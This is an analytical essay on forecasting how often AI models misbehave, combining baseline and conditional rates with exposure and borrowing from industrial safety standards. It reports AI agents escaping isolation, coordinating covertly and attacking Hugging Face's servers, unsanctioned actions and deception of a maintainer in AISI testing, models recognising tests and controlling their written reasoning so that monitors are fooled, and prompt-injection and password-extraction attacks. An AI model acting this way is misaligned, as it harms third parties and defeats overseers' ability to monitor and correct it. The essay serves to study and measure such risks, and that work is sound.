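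The improvement was uneven. If training had divided the odds of misbehavior by the same amount everywhere, the halving in replayed work would imply a honeypot rate of about 37 percent. OpenAI and its critics disagree about why the reductions were so much larger in some tests than in others.

Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, thinks the falls to zero are a bad sign. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, quotes him as saying they suggest "papering over specific problems rather than solving the underlying misaligned drives". Redwood Research's April 2026 essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes what such drives might be. It says current models pursue the appearance of success at a task, mostly because of a jumble of motivations that did well in training rather than a coherent plan to cause harm. If that is right, training could stop a model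 from attacking planted servers without making it less inclined to take other improper shortcuts.

The results fit this reading. The tests in which misaligned outcomes fell to zero include those modeled most closely on the Hugging Face incident, a failure OpenAI had strong reason to fix. In the simulated workplaces with the usual approval policy, misaligned outcomes fell by less than two-thirds.

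OpenAI says Astra learned something more general. It says it trained the model on a wide range of examples of good judgment, and penalized cheating and unauthorized actions wherever they came up. On September 9, six days after release, OpenAI clarified that it built the access-barrier test, and the test in which a reviewer refuses a risky command, only after Astra had finished training. It also said it made no honeypot training environments to target the honeypot test or reproduce the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI regards the results as some evidence that good behavior carries over to new situations.

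The clarification rules out the crudest version of the criticism, that OpenAI trained Astra on the test questions. OpenAI's best evidence is the access-barrier result, because a fall from 64 to 19 percent on a test that didn't exist during training is hard to explain as a fix for that test. But a new test can still closely resemble old training tasks. OpenAI also says that the other two tests came after training, but doesn't say this about the honeypot.

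The smaller fall in replayed work has innocent explanations too. OpenAI attributes most misbehavior in coding to overeagerness and to reading instructions too permissively, and training against blatant cheating might not reduce either by much. False alarms would also hide some of the improvement. If 20 of the flags for each model were mistaken, the true counts would have fallen from 53 to 14, which is a 74 percent drop rather than the 53 percent drop in flags.

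Astra may also have done well because it recognized the tests. OpenAI checked runs with good behavior for signs that reasoning about oversight had led to it, and found such reasoning sometimes more often and sometimes less often than in Sol. This check relies on the model's written reasoning, which Astra can control far better than Sol can. When told to follow a rule such as avoiding certain words in its reasoning, Astra succeeded 60.9 percent of the time in reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol. The check therefore can't rule out test recognition as an explanation.

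### What would settle it

The most useful test would compare Astra and Sol in new situations that tempt a model to finish a task improperly but don't resemble anything in Astra's training. People outside OpenAI would have to write the scenarios, ideally finalizing them before running either model. If Astra learned a general lesson, it should do much better than Sol in most of them. If OpenAI instead corrected particular cases, Astra's advantage should shrink as the scenarios become less like those cases. Each scenario could also come in more and less realistic versions, to check whether Astra recognizes tests. If its advantage disappeared in the more realistic versions, that would suggest it was behaving well because it recognized the test.

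AISI's supply-chain test comes closest so far, and Astra did worse on it than Sol. Help Net Security reports that Astra completed attacks in 29.2 percent of its runs, Sol in 6.3 percent, and GPT-5.5 in none. The 12 percent in Astra's system card is a different measurement, and the card gives no comparable figure for Sol. The test closely resembles the honeypot, with a very hard cyber task and an improper way to make progress. If Astra had learned not to take such shortcuts in general, its rate should have fallen here too.

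The result favors Greenblatt's reading, though not decisively. Completed attacks partly reflect skill, and Astra is the more skilled attacker. Astra also often asked for permission first, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did, though it sometimes went ahead without a real answer. AISI considers the models' awareness that they were in a simulation the main limitation of its results. Counting attempts in a more realistic version of the test would give stronger evidence.

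Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links OpenAI's decision to suspend the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra to the same kind of behavior. If that is correct, whatever OpenAI fixed in GPT-6 Astra didn't reliably prevent that behavior in its successor.

### From a low baseline rate to a low conditional rate

The reverse inference is that a model that behaves well in ordinary work would also behave well under pressure. Suppose two models each misbehave in 0.05 percent of ordinary tasks. In one task in 10 million, each model comes across a password that would let it switch off its monitoring. Model A misuses the password 0.05 percent of the time, and Model B misuses it 90 percent.

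A developer who replays 50,000 ordinary tasks will see about 25 failures from each model. The sample has only a 0.5 percent chance of including any task with the password, and even then a single extra failure wouldn't stand out among 25. The replay therefore can't distinguish the two models, even though one is 1,800 times as likely as the other to misuse the password.

Real models can differ in the same way, though by less. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 produced hateful content at almost the same rate in real traffic, 38 and 39 cases per 100,000 responses. On the challenging prompts, GPT-5.1 failed 15.9 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 failed 5.7 percent. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5 also looked alike in Anthropic's monitoring but differed in AISI's sabotage test.

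*GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a review on LessWrong, criticizes both Anthropic and OpenAI for basing general claims about a model's alignment on figures from mundane tasks. The objection is right about situations that mundane tasks don't contain, but the figures still carry some information. A model that is careless with files in ordinary work will probably be careless with them under a deadline, because the same habit affects its work in both cases.

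The inference is weakest when the condition gives the model a motive or an opportunity that ordinary work lacks. A driver's clean record in Florida is decent evidence that she doesn't speed, but very little evidence of how she handles ice. Developers may weaken the inference further by correcting the failures that show up in everyday use, which lowers the baseline rate without necessarily changing how the model behaves in situations that rarely come up.

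## Combining the two rates with how often the condition occurs

Anyone forecasting how often a deployed model will misbehave needs both the baseline rate, b, and the conditional rate, c, because neither can substitute for the other. They also need the exposure, q, the share of deployed tasks in which the condition occurs. The overall rate of misbehavior is then r = (1 − q)b + qc. The formula is simple, but it is hard to find a value for q and to make sure that rates measured in one place apply in another.

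### Where the formula comes from

The formula follows from the law of total probability. If exactly one of several cases must hold, the probability of an event is the probability of each case times the probability of the event in that case, added up over all the cases. Pick a deployed task at random, and let C mean that the condition is present and M that the model misbehaves. Then:

P(M) = P(not C) × P(M | not C) + P(C) × P(M | C)

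The vertical bar means "given". P(C) is the exposure q, P(M | not C) is the baseline rate b, and P(M | C) is the conditional rate c. Substituting these gives r = (1 − q)b + qc.

Counting tasks gives the same result. Out of N tasks, qN contain the condition, and the model misbehaves in cqN of them. It also misbehaves in b(1 − q)N of the other (1 − q)N tasks. Adding the two counts and dividing by N gives r.

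This formula is just arithmetic, so it holds for any model as long as every rate uses the same unit and the same definition of misbehavior. Astra's coding replay and AISI's cyber simulation use different units, so their results can't be combined in the formula without conversion. The forecast can also be wrong if b, c or q comes from a setting unlike the one being forecast.

### A worked example

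Suppose an agent handles 10 million tasks a day and misbehaves in one ordinary task in a million. In one task in 100,000 it comes across an administrator's password that it has no permission to use, and it uses the password in 20 percent of those tasks.

Ordinary tasks then produce about 10 incidents a day. The password turns up in 100 tasks a day, and those tasks produce 20 incidents. The overall rate is about 3 in a million, and two-thirds of the incidents come from the 0.001 percent of tasks in which the password turns up.

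The two sources are equal when (1 − q)b = qc, which gives q = b / (b + c). When b is much smaller than c, this break-even exposure is close to b/c, or 5 in a million here. A developer can calculate it from two test results without knowing the true exposure. The developer then has to estimate whether the agent will find such a password in more or fewer than 50 tasks a day, which is easier than estimating the exact number.

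The table shows what happens if the developer knows only that the exposure lies somewhere between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10,000.

| Exposure | Tasks a day with the password | Incidents from the password | All incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 0.2 | 10.2 |
| 5 in a million | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 20 | 30 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 210 |

Uncertainty about how often the condition occurs (q) affects the forecast far more here than uncertainty about the model's conditional rate (c). If testing had narrowed c only to between 10 and 40 percent, the third row would range from 10 to 40 incidents from the password, while the uncertainty in q gives a range from 0.2 to 200. Running the stress test another thousand times would make the estimate of c more precise but barely narrow the forecast.

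A guess in the middle of the range is also likely to underestimate the expected number of incidents. Suppose the developer considers every order of magnitude between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10,000 equally likely. The middle value is about 3 in a million, which implies 6 incidents a day from the password. But the high values pull the average exposure up to about 14 in a million, so the expected number is 29 a day.

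Replaying past tasks wouldn't reliably detect incidents caused by the password. If the exposure rate were 1 in 100,000, a sample as large as Astra's coding replay (54,218 tasks) would contain no such incidents about 90 percent of the time. At 1 in 10,000, the password would cause 95 percent of all incidents, but the sample would still contain none of those about a third of the time.

Searching for the password is easier than searching for its misuse, because the password appears five times as often. If a search of the same 54,218 tasks found no password, the rule of three would put the exposure below about 55 in a million. That still allows 110 incidents a day, but it nearly halves the top of the range. The search also doesn't require running the new model, although the new model might look in places the old one didn't.

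### Several conditions

With several conditions that never occur together, each gets its own term:

r = q₀b + q₁c₁ + q₂c₂ + … + qₖcₖ

Here q₀ is the share of tasks with none of the conditions, so all the q's add up to 1. The rate on those tasks is b.

A common condition that rarely leads to misbehavior can cause more incidents than a rare condition that often does. Suppose one task in a million contains a threat to replace the model, and the model misbehaves in half of those tasks. Suppose also that 1 percent of tasks run into an access barrier, and the model misbehaves in 0.1 percent of those. In 10 million tasks, the threats lead to 5 incidents and the access barriers to 100. A tester who ranked the two conditions by conditional rate would put the threat first, even though it causes a twentieth as many incidents.

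Real conditions overlap, and if some tasks contain both a threat and a barrier, adding the two terms counts those tasks twice. The tester can avoid this by splitting the tasks into three groups (threat only, barrier only, and both), each with its own exposure and rate. The rate for "both" has to be measured, since a threat might make a model much more likely to get around a barrier, or make no difference.

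The number of groups grows quickly with each added factor. Twelve yes-or-no factors, the number AISI varied in *Propensity Inference*, have 4,096 combinations. No one will measure them all, so a developer has to merge groups in which the model behaves similarly and accept some error.

### Weighting by severity

Incidents also differ in how much harm they do. If s₀ is the average harm from an incident in ordinary use and s₁ the average harm from one under the condition, the expected harm per task is:

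h = (1 − q)b·s₀ + qc·s₁

Multiplying by the number of tasks gives the expected total harm. The averages must cover only incidents, because the model causes no harm of this kind when it behaves well, however dangerous the situation.

Suppose misusing the administrator's password does 50 times as much harm as a typical ordinary incident. At an exposure of 1 in 100,000, the 20 password incidents then do as much harm as 1,000 ordinary ones, while ordinary use produces only 10. The break-even exposure also falls by a factor of 50, to about 1 in 10 million. That is the bottom of the developer's range, so the password accounts for at least about half the expected harm throughout that range. The developer still can't forecast the total, but can now decide that the password deserves attention without knowing q.

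An average can hide the worst outcomes, though. A thousand small losses and one disaster may have the same expected harm, but many people would accept only the small losses. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), part of an International Electrotechnical Commission standard, describes an approach for industry that doesn't rely on a single expected value. A regulator sets a maximum frequency for accidents that kill at least a given number of people, and lowers the maximum more steeply as the number rises if society is especially averse to large accidents. A developer could do the same for AI incidents by stating a tolerable frequency for each level of severity.

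### The same calculation in engineering

The standard is IEC 61508, which covers electronic systems that keep industrial equipment safe. An emergency shutdown system in a chemical plant, for example, does nothing for years and then has to work when a reactor overheats. Engineers call each such event a demand. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, give the formula for systems that face fewer than one demand a year:

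hazardous event frequency = average probability of failure on demand × demand rate

If the reactor overheats once every five years and the shutdown system fails 1 percent of the times it is needed, a hazardous event should occur about once in 500 years. The 1 percent (the probability of failure on demand) corresponds to c, and the rate of overheating (the demand rate) corresponds to q times the number of tasks.

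The standard uses a different measure for systems in constant use. For a railway signaling function that controls a switch in the track, Lundteigen and Rausand suggest the frequency of dangerous failures per hour, because such a failure can cause an accident even if no rare event occurs first. This measure is closer to the baseline rate. A language model needs both measures, since the same model handles routine work and emergencies.

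Safety engineers often work backward from the accident frequency they can tolerate, using an estimate of the demand rate to calculate how reliable the safety system has to be. In the password example, a developer who could tolerate one misuse a day and expected 100 exposures a day would need c to be at most 1 percent. If there might be 1,000 exposures a day, c would have to be at most 0.1 percent.

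The formula becomes less accurate as demands grow more frequent. *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode* (Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues, 2015) found that in an example with two redundant channels, the formula remains usable but greatly overestimates the danger. One likely reason is that frequent demands reveal a fault early, so engineers can repair it. Similarly, if a flaw in an AI model causes 20 incidents a day, the developer will probably discover it within weeks and can then retrain the model or block the behavior. If the condition arises only once a year, the flaw may still be there when it does.

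A more serious limit of the comparison is that a model's tendency to misuse a password is more like a software error than a worn valve. The IEC standard distinguishes random hardware failures, whose rates engineers can estimate reasonably well, from systematic failures such as software errors, whose probability they generally can't quantify. For systematic failures, the standard relies mainly on requirements for how engineers design and check the system. It also limits the reliability anyone can claim for a single safety system. At low demand, the target can't be better than one failure in 100,000 demands.

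### Exposure classes in cars

Car makers face the same difficulty with exposure. A steering fault is much more dangerous at highway speed than in a parking lot, so its risk depends on how much time cars spend in each situation. ISO 26262, which ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) describes as an adaptation of IEC 61508, therefore groups situations into broad exposure classes, from E0 ("incredible") to E4 ("high probability").

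The analyst combines the exposure class with the severity of the possible injuries and how easily the driver or others could avoid them. The result sets the level of the safety requirements, from A to D, with D the strictest. For the most severe and least controllable hazards, E1 leads to level A, E2 to B, E3 to C and E4 to D.

Developers could classify conditions for AI models in a similar way. They can often tell whether a condition occurs in closer to one in a thousand tasks or one in a million, even though they may not be able to tell whether it occurs in 8 or 14 tasks per million. Controllability would also be useful, because r counts every case of misbehavior, including those that a monitor or a person stops before any harm is done.

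### Attackers who choose the condition and try again

In the password example, the agent encounters the condition at a steady rate. When an attacker creates the condition on purpose, exposure can jump without any change in the model. Suppose a prompt-injection attack works 20 percent of the time and appears in 100 tasks a day, causing 20 incidents a day. If someone posts it online and 1,000 people each try it ten times a day, it will cause another 2,000 a day. A forecast based on last month's traffic would be too low by a factor of about 100.

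Exposure to attacks also depends on c, because attackers prefer attacks that work. Lowering c therefore makes each attempt less likely to succeed and also discourages attempts. Conversely, a new weakness may attract attempts that don't appear in past logs.

Retries can cancel out a lower c. If an attacker makes 100 independent tries, cutting c from 1 to 0.1 percent reduces the chance of at least one success from about 63 to 10 percent, but making 1,000 tries raises it back to about 63 percent. Limiting the number of attempts is therefore as valuable as making the model more resistant.

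Attempts are rarely independent. In Anthropic's coding test, an attacker made 200 attempts on Claude Opus 5 in each of 40 scenarios, and 0.56 percent of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 27 scenarios. The attacker succeeded in 13, so the successes were concentrated in the scenarios where the model was weak. An attacker who can choose the target would choose those scenarios, and the average over all 40 would understate the danger.

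### Agents that create their own situations

A model can also bring about the condition itself. The clearest case is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, the set of hacking exercises, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some agents found a way to leave messages for each other. Others discovered the messages, and the agents began sharing findings and dividing up the work. They reached the internet, which OpenAI hadn't allowed, and broke into Hugging Face's servers.

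An agent that found the message board was in a situation that no one at OpenAI had designed, with other agents urging it to help break the rules. An estimate of how often agents would face that condition, based on the records of earlier models, would probably have been near zero.

At OpenAI's offices, three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which both study AI risk, examined the agents' messages and reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent quickly joined.

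The 90 percent is a conditional rate, and the overall rate was far lower. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, for example, about 6 percent used the board and 3.5 percent joined the attack. But the agents on the board weren't a random sample. Many had been stuck on impossible tasks and were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board might not have had the same effect on the other agents.

Agents that put in more effort were also more exposed to the condition. OpenAI attributes most of the incident to agents that used an extremely large amount of reasoning. An agent that keeps searching for days creates more chances for itself to discover a message board than one that gives up after an hour. A value of q measured on short tasks may therefore be too low for long ones.

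Task difficulty also mattered. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Few customers give an agent impossible hacking problems, but many will sometimes ask for something that can't be done, and a developer could measure how often this happens.

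### Copies that fail together

The formula gives the expected number of incidents but not how they are spread over time. Suppose 1,000 copies of a model each have a 1 percent chance of misbehaving on a given day, so the expected number is 10 incidents a day. If the copies fail independently, the developer will see around 10 incidents almost every day and hardly ever more than 25. If they all respond to the same trigger, there will be 1,000 incidents on one day in 100 and none on the rest.

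A security team that can handle 25 incidents a day would manage in the first case but be overwhelmed in the second. A 30-day trial would also probably miss the problem in the second case, because there is about a 74 percent chance that no incidents would occur in that time.

Copies of one model have the same weights (the numbers that training produces), so they tend to share weaknesses. In the Hugging Face incident they also influenced each other. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents recognized that the attack was out of scope and unethical but joined partly because they were inclined to help their peers. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped because its action was unauthorized, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". But some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

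Joint failures can do more harm than the same number of separate ones. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached milestones together that they couldn't have reached alone, often because some were willing to fail their own task to get information for the group. Multiplying the average harm from one agent by 700 would leave out this effect, so severity has to be estimated for the group as a whole.

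IEC notes that duplicating identical hardware works very well against random failures but does little against systematic ones, because a software error affects every copy. For the same reason, a second copy of a model may be a poor monitor of the first. If each copy misses 1 percent of dangerous actions, the pair would let through 1 in 10,000 if their failures were independent, but 1 in 100 if both missed exactly the same actions.

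### When the test doesn't match the condition

A forecast can be wrong if the tester's mix of scenarios differs from the mix in deployment. Suppose the model misuses the administrator's password 1 percent of the time when a note says that only staff may use it, and 39 percent of the time when there is no note. A test with equal numbers of each case would give a rate of 20 percent. If nine in ten real cases include the note, the true rate is 4.8 percent, and the forecast of 20 incidents a day should be about 5.

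The software around the model can matter even more. After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. In this test, the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the software and standing instructions of the production version of ChatGPT. A conditional rate measured without them could therefore be 100 times too high for customers. That rate would still be right for the internal evaluations in which the attack happened, because they ran without these protections.

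A tester may also misidentify the condition. In the Hugging Face attack, many of the agents had already worked out the correct answers. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, because they believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer. OpenAI's version didn't check. A tester who took the trigger to be "the answers are on someone else's server" might have tested whether agents would steal answers and missed a behavior that depended on a false belief about the scorer.

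### Testing and training count as exposure

A forecast based only on customers' tasks would have left out the Hugging Face incident altogether, since it took place during internal testing. To include such cases, a developer can apply the formula separately to each setting and add up the results:

expected incidents = N₁r₁ + N₂r₂ + … + Nₖrₖ

The settings might be customer use, employee use, testing and training. N is the number of tasks or runs in each setting, and each setting's r is calculated from its own b, c and q.

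Testing involves far fewer runs than customer use, but testers create dangerous conditions deliberately. Suppose the developer in the password example also runs 5,000 tests a day and plants the password in every one. At the same conditional rate, the model will misuse the password 1,000 times a day in testing and 20 times a day among customers. Nearly all the misuses in testing should be harmless, because the tests run in isolation. If 1 percent of those misuses affect real systems, testing adds 10 real incidents a day, half as many as customer use. Containment can also fail for many runs at once, as it did at OpenAI, so testing might average 10 incidents a day but go months without any and then have hundreds together.

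AISI's July incident, in which models took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, also happened during testing. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 43 runs for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The five other models took no such actions in their 44 runs. Both of Sol's actions came from a single run, so the counts imply that the other nine runs with unsanctioned actions were Mythos 5's. That is 21 percent of Mythos 5's runs, compared with 3 percent of Sol's.

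These percentages are poor estimates of c, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left behind accounts and other material that later agents found and reused, and most of the 19 actions belonged to one connected line of activity. The setup was also unusual, because AISI had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and allowed internet access, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behavior, since agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had what they needed. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behavior is in other contexts.

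The incident still belongs in the exposure count, whatever the rate would be elsewhere, because the agents tried to deceive real people. This is true even though a maintainer refused the malicious code and AISI's investigation found no resulting harm.

Training also needs its own term because it can change the model. During a training run in May 2026, an OpenAI agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file, and by the end of the month an agent had reached the internet without permission. OpenAI found that attempts to probe its systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. Training reinforced this behavior, and OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to do similar things in the July tests. Exposure in training can therefore cause incidents at the time and raise c later.

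Developers can count these exposures only if they monitor the runs. OpenAI was already monitoring its models' written reasoning in many large training runs and in most of its employees' coding work, but not in the evaluations where the attack began. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It could also use the monitoring records to estimate q in those settings.

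## Estimating misbehavior too rare to appear in a test sample

Some failures are too rare to appear in any test of practical size. By the rule of three, even if a million test queries produce no failures, a service that answers billions of queries could still produce thousands. Researchers estimate the rate of such failures in two main ways. They extrapolate from the queries that came closest to causing a failure, or they deliberately make failures more common and then correct the estimate for the increase.

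Both approaches start from individual queries. The elicitation probability of a query is the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior, which is the earlier p(x) with x as a single query. The overall rate, r, is the average elicitation probability over all deployed queries, and the worst case is the highest elicitation probability among them. A named condition, such as a threat of shutdown, is a broad group of queries, and the conditional rate, c, is the average elicitation probability within that group.

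A low maximum elicitation probability doesn't guarantee few failures. If 500,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a failure, no single query looks dangerous, but they will produce about five failures in total.

### Forecasting from the riskiest test queries

A single test answer either shows the behavior or doesn't, so a test without failures gives a forecaster almost nothing to extrapolate from. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, got around this by measuring how close each query came to causing a failure. Their method has five steps:

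1. Draw test queries at random from the same population as the deployed ones.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, p.
3. Convert p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities.
4. Take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of test queries that reach it.
5. Extend the line to the score that one query in n should reach, and convert it back to a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of n deployed queries.

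Step 2 is the hardest, because p may be far too small to estimate by running the query repeatedly. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues chose one harmful answer in advance and calculated its exact probability from the model's probability for each token. This takes a single pass through the model, but it misses every other wording of the same answer. In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and counted the harmful ones, which is more realistic but takes much more computation.

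The straight line in step 4 comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three distributions. In one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the fraction of queries that reach a given score shrinks by the same factor with each fixed increase in that score, which gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Jones and colleagues expected a Gumbel distribution partly by analogy with the scaling laws that describe how models improve with training. That analogy isn't a proof, so the main evidence for the line is how well it fits.

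### A worked extrapolation

On this scale, a straight line means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. One in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest has a probability of 10⁻⁴. In base 10, −log p has fallen from 6 to 4, so the forecast multiplies it by two-thirds for each further tenfold increase in queries.

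| One query in | Exponent | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 million | 1.19 | 6.5% | Forecast |

If the developer had run each test query once, the test would almost certainly have shown no failures. Yet the forecast is that the model will fail about once in every 60 tries on the worst of 100,000 deployment queries.

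The forecast depends heavily on which high-risk queries happen to be in the test sample. If the riskiest test query's probability were about a third as high (10⁻⁴·⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴), the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about a sixth as high (0.3 percent instead of 1.7 percent). Fitting the line to ten queries instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

### How far the forecasts reached

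Jones and colleagues first tested the method on misuse. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured each query's elicitation probability for two older Claude models and their base versions. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

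Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports that 86 percent of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of 10 of the truth. Across all the sample sizes in the paper, 72 percent were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72 percent figure cover the same forecasts, the 28 percent that missed by more than a factor of 10 must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

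They also forecast the probability that at least one of n deployed queries produces the behavior when the model answers each query once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

These forecasts extrapolated from 1,000 queries to as many as 500,000, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude. They confirmed that this risk can be high even when each query has a low probability of eliciting misbehavior.

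The second set of tests was closer to misbehavior in ordinary work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received one of about 100,000 system prompts, which assigned it a field of work and a personality, and then answered two-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The average forecast error for the worst system prompt was 0.05 on the probability scale, compared with 0.12 for the bell-curve method. But a developer most needs a forecast when no system prompt in the test made the misaligned answer more likely than not. In those cases the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the bell-curve method, a much smaller advantage. A model's multiple-choice answers are also weak evidence of what it would do with real tools.

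Jones and colleagues could check the forecasts only on sets small enough to measure in full. They expect the same line to extend to billions of queries, but no one has verified this.

### When the forecast is too low

For a safety decision, overestimating risk is usually less harmful than underestimating it. In the misuse tests, the forecasts for the worst query were too low only 34 percent of the time. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain why the forecast tends to err high, and when it doesn't, in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (first released as *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*).

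The method treats the riskiest of 1,000 test queries as a one-in-1,000 query. That query's true rarity varies from sample to sample, but averages about 1 in 1,800 on a logarithmic scale. The method therefore tends to treat a given level of risk as more common than it is. The error is largest for the top score, so the fitted line is too steep on average and the forecast risk grows too fast.

The shape of the tail can add error to the forecast, making it too high if risk grows more slowly than the line implies and too low if it grows faster.

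The most dangerous error occurs when the test set misses a rare kind of query that appears in deployment and often makes the model fail. Schwarzer and Niekum created this situation with a small model that had to keep a password secret. Most of the prompts were moderately effective attempts to extract it, but 0.32 percent were attacks optimized against the model. A test set of 44 prompts has about an 87 percent chance of containing none of the optimized attacks, while a deployment of 891 contains about three. If the test set contains none, the line describes only the milder prompts, and the forecast is too low.

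In this case, the conditional rate is high but the exposure is small. Suppose that, besides the queries in the worked extrapolation, one query in 100,000 exposes an administrator's password, and the model misuses it 20 percent of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99 percent chance of missing the password. If it does, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries stays at 1.7 percent. But a deployment of that size has a 63 percent chance of including the password, and then the true probability of misbehavior on the worst query is at least 20 percent, 12 times the forecast. Fitting a better curve wouldn't help if the model's behavior on the other queries reveals little about what it does with passwords.

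The forecast can also be too low on prompts that no one designed to defeat it. Schwarzer and Niekum tested 11 language models on WildChat prompts marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all 11 models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from a test of 250 prompts to a deployment of 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

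Their remedy is to train the model itself to reduce the forecast's error, repeatedly splitting a large set of tasks into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. On new passwords, the squared error fell by a factor of about 60. Training for predictability alone can make the model riskier. In one version without a safeguard, the forecast improved while the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11 percent to over 50 percent. The main method therefore blocks any direct push toward higher risk. It still needs examples of the rare kind of task during training, so it can't prepare a model for a kind that no one has collected.

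### Importance sampling

When testers know which queries are dangerous, they can include far more of them than deployment does and then correct the result. This is importance sampling. Each test result gets a weight:

weight = share of deployed queries of this kind / share of test queries of this kind

The overall rate is then the sum of the failures' weights divided by the number of tests. Pinterest uses the same method to correct for checking risky posts more often.

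The password example from the previous chapter shows how this turns a stress-test rate into an overall rate. One in 100,000 deployed tasks exposes the password, and nine-tenths of those include a note that only staff may use it. A tester runs 1,000 tasks that expose the password, half of them with the note.

| Kind of task | Deployed share | Test share | Weight | Failures | Weight × failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
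| Password with note | 9 in a million | 50% | 0.000018 | 5 | 0.00009 |
| Password without note | 1 in a million | 50% | 0.000002 | 195 | 0.00039 |

The stress-test rate is 200 failures in 1,000 runs, or 20 percent. Dividing the weighted total of 0.00048 by the 1,000 runs gives about 0.5 failures per million deployed tasks. At 10 million tasks a day, the model would misuse the password about five times a day, which matches the corrected figure in the previous chapter. The test included no ordinary tasks, so the tester still has to add the failures from those, as in the total-probability formula.

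The correction works badly when a failure occurs on a kind of task the tester rarely sampled. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 test tasks were ordinary ones. Each would have a weight of about 100, so a single failure among them would raise the estimated overall rate to about 10 percent. Importance sampling helps when the test concentrates on the tasks that produce most failures.

### Low probability estimation

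The Alignment Research Center (ARC) brought importance sampling to rare language-model outputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines low probability estimation as estimating how often inputs from a specified distribution lead to a given output, when the probability is too small for random sampling. Wu and Hilton used tiny models with one, two or four layers, and estimated how often random strings of tokens would make a particular token the model's most likely next token. They obtained the true probabilities from about 4 billion samples, and these ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs of the model.

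Importance sampling did best, ahead of methods that model the numbers inside the network and extrapolate from them. But it has to find inputs that trigger the output, which is sometimes infeasible. ARC gives the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that no one can work backward from output to input. The probability of any particular output is easy to calculate by treating the hash as random, but importance sampling would fail to find an input that produces it and would give an estimate of zero.

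Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, confirmed that importance sampling often returns an estimate of zero for the rarest outputs. Their alternative, multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event might be split into six stages, with one in ten cases passing each stage. The method estimates the pass rate at each stage, starting from the cases that passed the previous one, and multiplies the rates. It generally beat the strongest older method when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate. A developer therefore has to decide which error is worse before choosing a method.

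### Rare answers to a single query

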